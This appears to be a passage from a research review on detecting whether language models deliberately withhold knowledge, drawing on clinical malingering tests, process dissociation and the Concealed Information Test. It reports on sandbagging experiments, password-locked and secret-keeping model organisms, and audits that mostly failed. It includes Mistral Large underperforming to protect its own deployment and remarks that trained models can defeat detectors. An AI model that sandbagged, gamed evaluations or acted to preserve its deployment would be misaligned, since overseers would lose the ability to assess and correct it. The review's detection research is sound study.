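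Another check is to disable some attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. Ren and Wang disabled the ten heads whose attention to earlier appearances of a word best predicted priming. In a Llama base model, priming fell from 6.89 to 2.62, while disabling random heads left it at 6.12. If disabling such heads lowered $A$ and left $C$ unchanged, that would be some evidence that $A$ and $C$ reflect different processes. The estimates alone are not evidence of this. Barth cites work from 1995 in which data from a single-process model looked like the product of two separate processes. A language model also computes one set of probabilities for each prompt, so nothing inside it has to correspond to control succeeding or failing.

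Floor effects are likely to be the main practical problem. If the word is too easy to exclude, the design can measure $C$ but not $A$. Longer documents and smaller models would make exclusion harder. The researcher should also stop the model from writing out its reasoning in the main test, because drafting a word and then looking for it in the document is the strategy that produces paradoxical estimates in people.

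### Access without motive

If the estimate passes these checks, a $C$ clearly above zero shows that the model has access to the information, meaning it can use the information in an answer when told to and keep it out when told not to. A $C$ near zero with an $A$ above zero suggests that the model possesses the information but lacks access to it, at least under those two instructions.

What counts as control depends on the instructions. Mong, McCabe and Clegg (2012), in *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation*, trained 46 students on two sequences, one in each half of the experiment. Under inclusion, students had to call a sequence old if it came from either half, and under exclusion, only if it came from one particular half. A student who recognised a sequence but had forgotten when it appeared could not exclude it, and the equations would count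 that memory as automatic. Similarly, a model might be able to state the word "scalp" if asked, but not tell whether it came from the document or from the user's message. Its $C$ would then be low in a test that required it to exclude only words from the document.

Neither estimate measures motive, because the experimenter dictates what the model should do with the information in both conditions. Two models could both have a $C$ of 0.90 even if one mentions a relevant hint whenever it answers a question and the other leaves it out. The estimates would not distinguish these models or explain the omission. A low $C$ does not rule out withholding either. A model that underperforms on purpose could give the same answers under both instructions, and the equations would classify any remaining influence as automatic. But if a model can follow complex instructions elsewhere and shows no control even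 when "scalp" is the last word of the document, lack of access to the word is an unlikely explanation.

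## When does scoring below chance prove knowledge?

Process dissociation can make a model that underperforms on purpose look like one that cannot control its use of information. Clinicians face a similar problem when a patient who stands to gain from a poor result fails a memory test. One of their methods, symptom validity testing, uses two-option questions, about half of which someone who knows nothing would get right by guessing. A patient who gets far fewer right probably recognises the right answers and avoids them.

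*A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* traces the method's popularity to Pankratz, Fausti and Peed, who used it in 1975 with a young patient who had repeatedly sought compensation and said he was deaf. In a hearing test of this kind, the examiner plays a sound on half the trials and asks on every trial whether there was one. In a memory test, the examiner asks questions with two plausible answers, one of them correct.

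### Counting the right answers

Suppose a person who claims to remember nothing about an event answers 100 such questions and gets 35 right. A guesser would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that a guesser gets 35 or fewer right is

$$P(X \le 35) = \sum_{k=0}^{35} \binom{100}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.002.$$

The calculation is one-sided because only low scores suggest avoidance. With a 5% limit on false accusations, the examiner would flag anyone with 41 or fewer right answers.

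The 0.002 is the probability that a guesser would score this low, not the probability that this person is guessing. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a man who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and said he remembered nothing of it. He got 14 of 20 questions about the crime wrong. A guesser would get 14 or more wrong 5.8% of the time, and Jelicic concluded that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. But the chance that it was genuine also depends on how common genuine amnesia is among people who claim it and how often people faking amnesia score this low. If people faking it get 14 or more wrong 40% of the time and half of all claims are genuine, 13% of people with this result really have amnesia. If nine claims in ten are genuine, 56% do.

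The binomial calculation also assumes that both answers look equally plausible to someone who knows nothing. If the wrong answers sound slightly better, so that guessers pick the right one only 40% of the time, about 62% of them will score 41 or less out of 100 and appear to be feigning. Jelicic describes a check for this problem. Ten forensic psychologists first guessed the answers to 25 draft questions, and the examiners dropped five because one answer was more plausible than the other.

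### A test that misses most feigners

In *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment* (2024), Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues told 277 students to deny that they attended their own college, then asked them 46 questions about it, such as which of two names was the president's. They had removed questions that outsiders guessed correctly too often or too rarely, or that many students could not answer. They classed anyone with 16 or fewer right answers as lying, which caught 31% of the students. In seven earlier studies, similar tests caught 27% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

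The test misses people mainly because many of them see through it. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which about 40% of people told to feign ignorance said that they had avoided the right answers, while 45% to 50% had mixed right and wrong answers to look like guessers. People who mix their answers tend to switch between right and wrong about 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from guessing. Ashkenazi and colleagues caught another 10% of their students by looking for too many or too few switches. That check is unlikely to help with a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation, because the model has no record of whether its last answer was right or wrong.

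Below-chance scores can be even rarer in clinics. *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"* (Erdodi, 2023) found none among 470 patients who took two easy recognition tests. All 40 patients with dementia scored above chance, so even a score at chance was strong evidence that a patient was not trying. Clinicians therefore often use much higher cut-offs. On the Test of Memory Malingering, a score below 45 out of 50 suggests feigning. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* found that the test's cut-off caught 80% of people instructed to feign, with no false positives. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) still describes below-chance scores as the best sign of malingering.

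A high cut-off works only if the examiner knows how well people with a real impairment score. Nobody has comparable norms for language models, which can fail questions that look easy. Testing for below-chance scores is an attractive way to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because it doesn't require such norms.

### Three small models told to underperform

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered pilot testing whether sandbagging models score below chance. Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects with a single letter and no written reasoning.

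Each model answered every question under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. The first told the model to answer normally. The second told it to deliberately underperform and act like a much weaker model. The third warned of a high-stakes test without asking for poor performance. The fourth told the model to answer as a struggling student, to disagree with the consensus, or to pick the option least likely to be correct, with each version used for about a third of the questions.

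Cacioli decided in advance that the method would be worth pursuing if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% chance rate when the model was told to underperform. After correction for 12 tests, a combination needed an accuracy of about 6% or less to qualify, and none came close to that.

| Model and subject | Normal answers | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
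|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, physics | 33.8% | 26.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, law | 30.0% | 30.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen, psychology | 63.2% | 61.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, economics | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama, physics | 27.4% | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Llama, law | 26.4% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| Llama, psychology | 57.6% | 41.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama, economics | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Phi, physics | 25.7% | 22.4% | 5.4% |
| Phi, law | 27.4% | 23.8% | 8.4% |
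| Phi, psychology | 62.6% | 60.4% | 3.0% |
| Phi, economics | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |

When instructed to underperform, Qwen and Phi kept most of their answers, between 61% and 89% depending on the subject. Llama changed many more, but mostly by shifting towards the middle of the list, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. Under this instruction, its accuracy on physics questions rose by 32.7 percentage points when the right answer was E and fell by 22.7 points when it was A.

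The results for the least likely option show that Qwen and Phi could score below chance when the instruction spelled out what to do. Cacioli writes that these scores would remain significant after the same statistical correction, but with only about 167 questions per subject, just Qwen's scores in physics and economics and Phi's in psychology and economics seem to. Across all four subjects, both models were still clearly below chance. Qwen got about 38 of 668 questions right and Phi about 33, whereas guessing would give about 67.

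A possible explanation is that the instruction to "deliberately underperform" doesn't specify how. A model can follow it by answering carelessly or by favouring one letter, and neither requires finding the right answer first.

### When the options move

The pilot kept the options in their original order, so Llama's preference for E and F might have come from their content. A preregistered follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), tested the same three models on 2,000 questions twice under each instruction, once with the original order and once with the ten options rotated by one to nine places.

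Only Llama underperformed enough for the main analysis. When told to underperform, it chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, so it was favoring the position or the letter. However, the preregistered test, which compared its answers to individual questions, was ambiguous. Llama kept the same letter for 37.3% of the questions, short of the 50% that Cacioli had required, and chose the same content for 19.7%. Its other answers mostly moved among E, F and G.

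After the rotation, Llama was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E, and 4.3% when it was at A. Llama seldom chose A at all, so the score there, though well below 10%, doesn't show that it was avoiding right answers. It seems to have used some of what it knew to choose the correct answer at E, since it chose E for only about 47% of the remaining questions, assuming a tenth of the correct answers were at E.

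In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cacioli tested whether more specific instructions would produce real avoidance. Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B six instructions, ranging from a vague request to a two-step instruction to work out which answer is most likely correct and then choose a different one. Those two steps are exactly what feigners are expected to do in symptom validity testing.

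Given the two-step instruction, Llama-3-8B chose option I for 99.9% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 87.4%. Both also chose I every time the prompt contained only the answer format and no question. Their accuracy with the two-step instruction was 9.9% and 12.8%, compared with 38.4% and 40.8% when they answered normally. Under the ordinary instruction to underperform, they had still done better on questions they could normally answer, but with the two-step instruction this difference almost disappeared. When told to pick the least likely option, they still scored above chance, at 16.9% and 18.4%.

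These results may reflect how models follow instructions in a single step more than how they sandbag. The study included only one two-step instruction, and the models could not write down the right answer before choosing another.

### Larger models

In November 2026, *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* by Gan, Liang and colleagues provided the missing evidence from much larger models. The researchers told Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to get a set share of 250 four-option questions right. The models saw each question separately and could reason before answering.

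| Share to get right | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| no instruction | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | no result |

Gan and colleagues compared these scores with a floor that allows for any preference among letters. If $p_c$ is the share of questions whose right answer is letter $c$, and a model chooses that letter with probability $q_c$ regardless of the question, its expected accuracy is

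$$\sum_c p_c\,q_c,$$

which can't be lower than the smallest $p_c$. The rarest right answer was D, at 23.7%. Claude's 22.4% is too close to that floor to mean anything, but 1.2% is only three right answers in 250, which no fixed preference for a letter could plausibly produce.

The sudden drop in scores between the 60% and 40% targets may result from asking each question separately. A model told to get 40% of questions right should get any given question wrong with 60% probability. If it makes the likelier choice every time, it will get almost every question wrong. The low scores would then come from a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction.

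Size is probably part of why these models scored below chance and Cacioli's did not, since an open model with 4 billion parameters stayed at 89.6% when Gan and colleagues gave it a 40% target. But Claude and Gemini also had explicit targets and room to reason, so the comparison does not isolate size. The study reports no results for GPT-5.6 at targets of 60% or lower in the main comparison. No published test seems to cover models between Cacioli's and the frontier, or to show how often any model scores below chance without being told to underperform.

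### From a low score to a conclusion

A below-chance score shows that the answers depend on which option is correct, if the researcher has randomised the order of the options and ruled out a preference for particular labels. Suppose the right answer is the second of two options only 40% of the time, and a model always picks the second option. It will get 35 or fewer of 100 questions right about 18% of the time, while a model guessing at random would do so only 0.2% of the time. Putting the right answer in each position equally often, at random, gives a model that ignores the content a 50% chance of being right on each question.

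A model that scores below chance may still be responding only to the style of the options. If right answers tend to be longer or more precise, a model that picks the shortest or vaguest option will score below chance without knowing the subject. Researchers can check for this as examiners do with people, by testing whether someone without the relevant knowledge can tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

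The number of options also affects how much knowledge a low score implies. With two options, avoiding the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that gets 35% by avoidance could have got about 65%. With ten options, a model can avoid the right answer by recognising just one wrong answer. If it can do that for 76% of the questions and guesses on the rest, it can score 2.4%, as Qwen did in economics. With the same knowledge, it would get only about 11% when trying its best. Qwen's normal score of 54.6% is much better evidence that it knew the subject.

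A below-chance score also does not show intent, as Gan and colleagues say of their own results. Laubrock's reversed rankings and the preference for YES in the logic test by Villuri and colleagues led to below-chance scores, and neither requires a policy of avoiding the truth. The evidence of withholding is stronger for Claude and Gemini. Both answered nearly all the questions correctly without the instruction, so they had the information and could use it, and the instruction made them leave it out.

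A score at chance, however, doesn't show ignorance. Llama-3-8B's 9.9% under the two-step instruction looks like guessing, but the model normally got 38.4% right. GPT-5.6 normally scored 96.8% on the questions that Gan and colleagues used, but only 32.0% when told to answer as a beginner. That score was above chance, and the answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters, so neither a below-chance test nor a check for a favourite letter would have flagged it. Models can also learn to underperform more convincingly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that investigators could not reliably tell from answers alone which models had been trained to imitate a weaker one.

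## Can a recognition test reveal what a model conceals?

If a model convincingly imitates a weaker one, its answers give little sign of it. Police examiners have a similar difficulty with suspects who deny everything, so the Concealed Information Test ignores what the suspect says. The examiner presents a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys and records how the suspect's body responds to each. A stronger response to the true detail suggests that the suspect recognises it.

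### How the test works on people

Suppose a killer used a gun and the police have kept this secret. An examiner names a gun, a knife, a rope, a hammer and an axe to a suspect. An innocent suspect has no reason to respond differently to any of them, as *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures* explains. The gun stands out to the killer and triggers an orienting response, a reflex whose effects include a change in the skin's electrical conductance.

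The response to a single question is weak evidence, because an innocent person will respond most strongly to the gun one time in five. But if the examiner asks six such questions about different details, an innocent person has a 1.7% chance of responding most strongly to the true detail in four or more of them.

David Lykken tried the method in 1959 on people who had committed mock crimes and people who had not. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, skin conductance flagged 88% of the guilty and none of the innocent as guilty. In Lykken's second study, which used 25 biographical details, it identified all 20 participants. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites a later meta-analysis of laboratory studies that found average effects of 1.55 standard deviations for skin conductance,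 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. If the measurements are normally distributed with equal spread, these correspond to AUCs of about 0.86, 0.78 and 0.74. Japanese police run about 5,000 of these tests a year, although the results carry little weight in court, according to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012).

The test can't show where a memory came from. A suspect who read about the gun in a newspaper may respond like the killer. *It's a match!?* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2019) discusses asking about finer details as a partial remedy. If the press reported that the culprit escaped in a car, the examiner can ask about the make. But the culprit may not remember the make, so asking about finer details could let more guilty people pass. Responses also depend on how well someone took in a detail. In *P300 amplitudes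 in the concealed information test* (Gamer and Berti, 2012), 20 people tested a week after a mock crime had larger skin responses to central details than to peripheral ones. And some examinees deliberately distort their responses.

The test also does not detect lying. *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* stresses that the test is meant only to find out whether a suspect has certain knowledge, and *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* describes the target as information that a person "cannot or does not want to disclose". A positive result is therefore evidence that the person has the information, and the examiner needs other evidence to show that the person is deliberately hiding it.

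### The same test on hidden states

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026) adapted the test to multiple-choice questions. The wrong options serve as decoys, and the model's hidden states replace skin conductance.

The experimenter begins with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each one, a program records the hidden state at the last token of every option and subtracts the average state for the wrong options from the state for the correct one. The average of these differences is a direction, $w$. For a new question, the score of option $j$, with hidden state $x_j$, is its projection onto that direction:

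$$r_j = x_j \cdot w.$$

The option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. To flag possible concealment, the program then compares that score with the score of the option the model actually chose:

$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\text{chosen}}.$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and two known questions gave differences of (2, −1) and (2, 3). The direction is their average, (2, 1). If the options of a new question have the states (1, 1), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0), their scores are 3, 6, 2 and 2. The second option scores highest, so it is the one the model recognises. $D$ is 3 if the model answers with the first option and zero if it answers with the second.

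Dingeto told eight models from five families, including Gemma, Qwen and Llama, to answer against what they knew. When the models were concealing the answer, the correct option had the highest score on 70% to 87% of questions. When they did not know the answer, the rate was 28% to 40%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Other tests used models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger or password, and models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge.

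| Model and condition | Correct option recognised | Same measure on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Gemma trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locked Gemma from another team | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma after unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after unlearning | 0.36 | 0.35 |

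When a model lies about a question with only two options, a probe can score well trivially by detecting which answer the model is about to give and choosing the other. One such probe scored 98.5%. When Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, its score fell to chance, while the contrast between options still worked.

The direction also seems to influence which answer the model chooses. Dingeto added it to the hidden states at a wrong option's tokens and checked whether Gemma then chose that option. Gemma did so in 18.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size and none for a direction that favours the option's letter in the output. In phi-4 the rate was 12.2%. The intervention therefore failed in most cases, and Dingeto did not establish that the model needs this direction to answer correctly.

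### Hidden or gone?

A developer who has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model wants to know whether the knowledge is gone or only missing from the model's answers. Dingeto distinguishes the two by whether a prompt, password or trigger can restore the capability without changing the weights. If one can, the model was concealing the capability, and recognition stayed high in those cases.

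Recognition of the same questions fell from 0.85 to 0.39 in Gemma after an unlearning method called RMU was applied. When Dingeto removed only knowledge of cybersecurity, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Biology and chemistry both remained readable. In another model, Zephyr, recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and to 0.51 after a different method.

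"Gone" may be too strong a word. RMU works by distorting the model's internal representations of the unwanted material, and the test reads those representations. A low score therefore shows that the answer no longer stands out in the usual place. Light retraining can restore some of the lost capability, as Dingeto accepts, so the weights must still contain something useful. A low score also looks the same whether a model has lost an answer or never had it. Still, if neither ordinary prompts nor the recognition test reveals the answer, there is no good evidence that the model is withholding it.

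### What the test takes for granted

Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs neither a second, honest model nor an outside list of truths. It does need some questions that the model answers honestly, but ten were enough to reach 0.82 on Gemma. A direction fitted on questions about hazardous topics also scored 0.815 on general knowledge questions, so an auditor who suspects a model of hiding what it knows about biology could fit the direction on history questions.

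When a model answers honestly, the correct option is also the one it is about to choose, so a direction fitted on honest answers could track either correctness or the model's upcoming choice. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that when the model lied, probes fitted this way followed the truth in the middle layers but reversed in later ones. In Dingeto's tests, the direction picked the correct option rather than the model's wrong answer, which suggests that it tracked correctness. But recognition in Gemma peaked at layer 24 of 43 and faded towards the output, so the choice of layer matters, and an auditor who doesn't know the concealed answers can't use them to check that choice.

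The score $D$ also requires an earlier version of the model, from before the training that may have taught it to conceal, because the score's direction comes from that version. Developers have such a version when they check their own unlearning. If a model learned to conceal during its original training, a clean version may not exist. Even with one, the results were modest for the sandbagger that Dingeto trained. $D$ separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a detector that used only the model's outputs. For the password-locked Gemma, the AUCs were 0.892 and 0.845, and combining the two detectors raised the AUC to 0.929.

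It is harder to tell whether the direction tracks recognition or plausibility. In the test on people, the gun is no more plausible as a murder weapon than the knife, so only memory can single it out. In an exam question, a model can pick out the correct option without remembering it, by working out the answer or judging which option fits the question best. The known questions are also probably easier than the unknown ones, so their correct options may look more plausible to any reader. Wording alone can't explain the results, because unlearning lowered the scores while the questions and options stayed the same, and a classifier given only the text of the options was right just 30% of the time. But the steering result doesn't distinguish recognition from plausibility, since making a wrong option seem more plausible would also lead the model to choose it.

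On an exam, it may not matter much whether a model could recall the answer or only recognized it among the options, because it could have chosen the right option either way. The difference matters more for facts the model would have to recall unaided, because seeing the options can let it identify an answer it could not have produced, as happened with "unilateralism". Dingeto's extension to free answers avoids this problem by using candidates the model wrote itself. The correct answer from a model trained to sandbag got the highest score in 74% of cases, but a classifier that used only the text reached 68%.

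Dingeto also found that a model trained against the readout can defeat it.

### Other planted secrets

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the game Taboo. Each copy gave hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to imitate.

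Asking the models for their secret word never worked. Another language model that read their hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models, so the knowledge clearly affected their answers. The logit lens, applied to a layer about three quarters of the way through, ranked the word first at least once in ten attempts for 35% of the models, and in the top five for 75%. Reading the hints was therefore more effective than examining the models' internals, though a model that concealed its word better might not give any hints.

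The best evidence that the models had access to the secret word, which they had been trained not to say, came when the researchers started the reply with "My secret word is". Before a game, 15% of the models completed this sentence correctly at least once, and after three rounds of hints, 70% did.

One of the secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) was the user's gender. The model gave advice suited to a woman, for example, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers tested for this knowledge with questions whose right answer depended on gender, and the trained models did about as well as an ordinary model given the secret in its prompt. Starting the model's reply for it was again among the most effective ways to elicit the secret.

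Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a cruder approach. They added random noise to a model's weights, on the theory that noise should make an honest model worse but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform. Their measure is the improvement ratio

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the best accuracy at any noise level. In the models they told to underperform, the ratio ran from about 1.2 to 10.3. The same models answering normally never exceeded 1.15.

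The ratio exaggerates the contrast. An honest model with 90% accuracy cannot have a ratio above 1.11, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A model that scores 8% on four-option questions by avoiding the right answers would have a ratio of about 3 if the noise merely reduced it to guessing. That improvement would reveal no hidden knowledge beyond what the 8% score had already shown. The model's accuracy with noise is more informative than the ratio.

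One of their results meets that standard well. Mistral Large was told to do its best on mathematics problems but also read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and two versions with added noise solved all 30. A model with a true accuracy of two thirds would solve all 30 by luck at most five times in a million, so even 500 attempts would probably not produce a perfect score. The written reasoning is better evidence of a policy than the scores are. In the wrong answers, the model wrote that answering correctly might put its deployment at risk, while the two perfect versions didn't mention the note's incentive.

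### An audit that mostly failed

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a secret. Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether investigators could identify such models without being told. One team prepared five models. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on certain hacking exercises. The other three were harmless, but two had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages mid-argument.

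The investigators had 160 person-hours to study the models' transcripts, prompts and activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than coin tosses would get on average. They missed Cedar, which they described as the only model fit for release, and suspected all three harmless models. One of the harmless models was a copy of the small model that Cedar imitated, padded to look bigger. The investigators expected a model of that size to perform better, so they mistook its ordinary errors for sandbagging.

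Probes trained to recognise deception gave Cedar high scores, which fell when the password was present. But the double negatives also produced high scores, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. After the game, the researchers tried adding noise. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't, a difference far too small to identify a sandbagger with confidence.

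In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single correct example raised Cedar's scores so much that they identified it, which brought the total to two in five. Later analysis showed that the same training would have restored Oak's performance too. But it also raised a harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points. Such training is a good way to find out what a model can do, but a model that improves may have been underperforming without concealing anything.

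In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Cedar and Oak again after adding a small set of weights trained to make models describe their own learned behaviour. With these weights, the two models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. This is the most promising result on Cedar and Oak so far, but neither model ever described what it had actually learned to do, and two models are too few to show how often the method would work.

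A detector can also appear to work when it is only telling different models apart. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that classifies the text a model writes. It caught 89% of sandbagging answers when the honest and dishonest texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise each model's style, and it separated the texts of two honest models just as readily. An alternative method, which asks the same question in several contexts, caught 67% at a false-positive rate of 5%. It relies on the idea, set out in *Same Question, Different Lies*, that real ignorance looks the same each time, whereas a model feigning ignorance has to choose how to fail and may choose inconsistently. Dingeto's recognition score avoids the problem of style because it compares options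 within one question and one model.

### Why a planted secret is the best case, and why it may not carry over

Models with planted secrets, which researchers call model organisms, provide the strongest evidence of withholding because they are built to have information or a capability, to be able to use it, and to follow a policy of withholding it. To enter the auditing game, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given its password, and the password itself could not help with the task. The higher score shows that the model has the capability and can use it, and the training record shows why it usually does not.

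Unlocking a model with the password shows what it can do, but when locked it might imitate a weaker model without ever working out the right answer. It would then have the ability to find the answer but would not be concealing one. The recognition test helps here because Dingeto ran it on the locked models without the password. The score of 0.93 for the password-locked Gemma suggests that it had the right answer and gave another. The score of 0.63 for the model that imitated a weaker one, which is the closest of Dingeto's models to Cedar, is less convincing evidence of concealment.

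Training can also produce the behaviour without anything like an intention to hide. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model has probably learned a reflex and is not trying to make Alice believe anything. The reflex could still count as a policy of withholding. But a detector that works on reflexes may miss a model that reasons about what its users believe, and the reverse is equally possible.

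*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly hide. For instance, earlier versions of the model that was meant to believe its user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations. The researchers therefore built 13 organisms that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

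On these models, three detectors that had worked well on instructed lies did much worse. Average accuracy on lies and honest answers fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, from 0.85 to 0.50 for a classifier based on unrelated follow-up questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe applied to the model's state as it answers "did you lie?". A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had chosen training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. When Anthropic trained models to say whether they had lied, the AUC rose to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

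A detector's failure on a model organism is also ambiguous. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes that identified most hidden goals but reached an AUC of only 0.63 on a model trained to fail at mathematics. The paper's explanation is that the model did not believe it had the goal when asked. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model's own sandbagging. If that explanation is right, the model was not withholding anything when it earlier denied having the goal, although it had been built to withhold.

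Outside the laboratory there is usually no password or training record, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack natural examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Mistral Large is closer to a natural example than most, since nobody trained it to fail or told it to, but researchers still wrote the note that gave it a reason to. Cooney and colleagues add that anyone who verifies a hidden belief has already detected the lie in some way. Detectors can therefore be tested only on secrets that somebody can find, and their success rate on those doesn't show how well they would do on the rest.

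## How can withholding be told from inability, inattention or habit?

A researcher without a password or training record has to change the conditions and see which changes end the omission. If a broader question ends it, the model was probably answering the narrower one. If a small hint ends it, the model had trouble finding the answer. A model with a policy of withholding should respond to other changes, such as permission to disclose or a smaller penalty for disclosing.

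### A broader task

In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a small picture of a gorilla, although many had looked straight at it. Shin, whose models left dangerous findings out of work-ups of lung nodules, also ran a version of this experiment on four models. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right lung in 12 chest images, making 48 pictures. In one condition, the models had to count the pairs of ribs. In the other, they had to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

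While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. When told to describe everything, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. GPT-4o also reported objects in 36% of images that had none, but all four models distinguished images with objects from images without them, with a $d'$ between 1.38 and 2.32.

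The second instruction broadens the task but also tells the model to look for artificial objects. A plain request to describe the picture would be a fairer comparison. The experiment also did not measure what the models detected while counting. Probing an open model after the counting instruction could test whether information about the star was still present in the model.

Inattention may not explain the omissions. If a demanding task used up a model's attention, asking more questions about the nodule should have led to more omissions. Shin varied the number of questions in 24 of the text reports. With one question, almost no replies mentioned the dangerous finding, but with three, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 88% of cases, as average replies grew from 189 to 1,046 characters. The OpenAI models never mentioned the finding, however long their replies became. The models seem to differ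 in how strictly they interpret a narrow request.

That difference can be large. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the dangerous finding in 96% of reports even when it was told not to mention any other finding and that doing so would count as a failure. GPT-5 never mentioned it in a nodule work-up, although only nine pairs of replies were usable for that comparison.

The open question in the text experiment provides good evidence of possession and access, but the work-up request provides little evidence about policy. It would help to add a sentence to that request telling the model that other urgent findings are welcome. If the model still left them out, a narrow reading of the request could not explain the omission.

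### An easier search

A broader question doesn't help a model that can't find the answer. Xia and colleagues gave six models 21 attempts to produce the word for each of 2,406 English and Chinese definitions. One of the words was "unilateralism", which Qwen2.5-72B produced only after it had the first letter. Depending on the model, the models never produced 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. Among the failures that a four-option test could classify, the models recognised about 11 English words for every one they didn't. For Chinese words, the ratio was about five to one.

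Recognizing the right word is, on its own, weak evidence that a model knows it. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a tempting wrong one, the models chose it in 28% to 41% of cases. Asking the model to produce the word after a hint is a better test. In another 20 samples without a hint, the models produced 11.2% of the missing English words. They produced 61.6% when given the correct first letter and 4.8% when given a wrong one. In Chinese, giving the first character raised the rate from 4.5% to 34.3%.

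A model that was withholding a word would have no obvious reason to reveal it when given the first letter. Asking the models to think step by step, without a hint, also recovered 31 percentage points more of the English words than a matched retry, but only 6 points more of the Chinese words. The models could therefore find many of the English words with an ordinary prompt that gave them more room to search.

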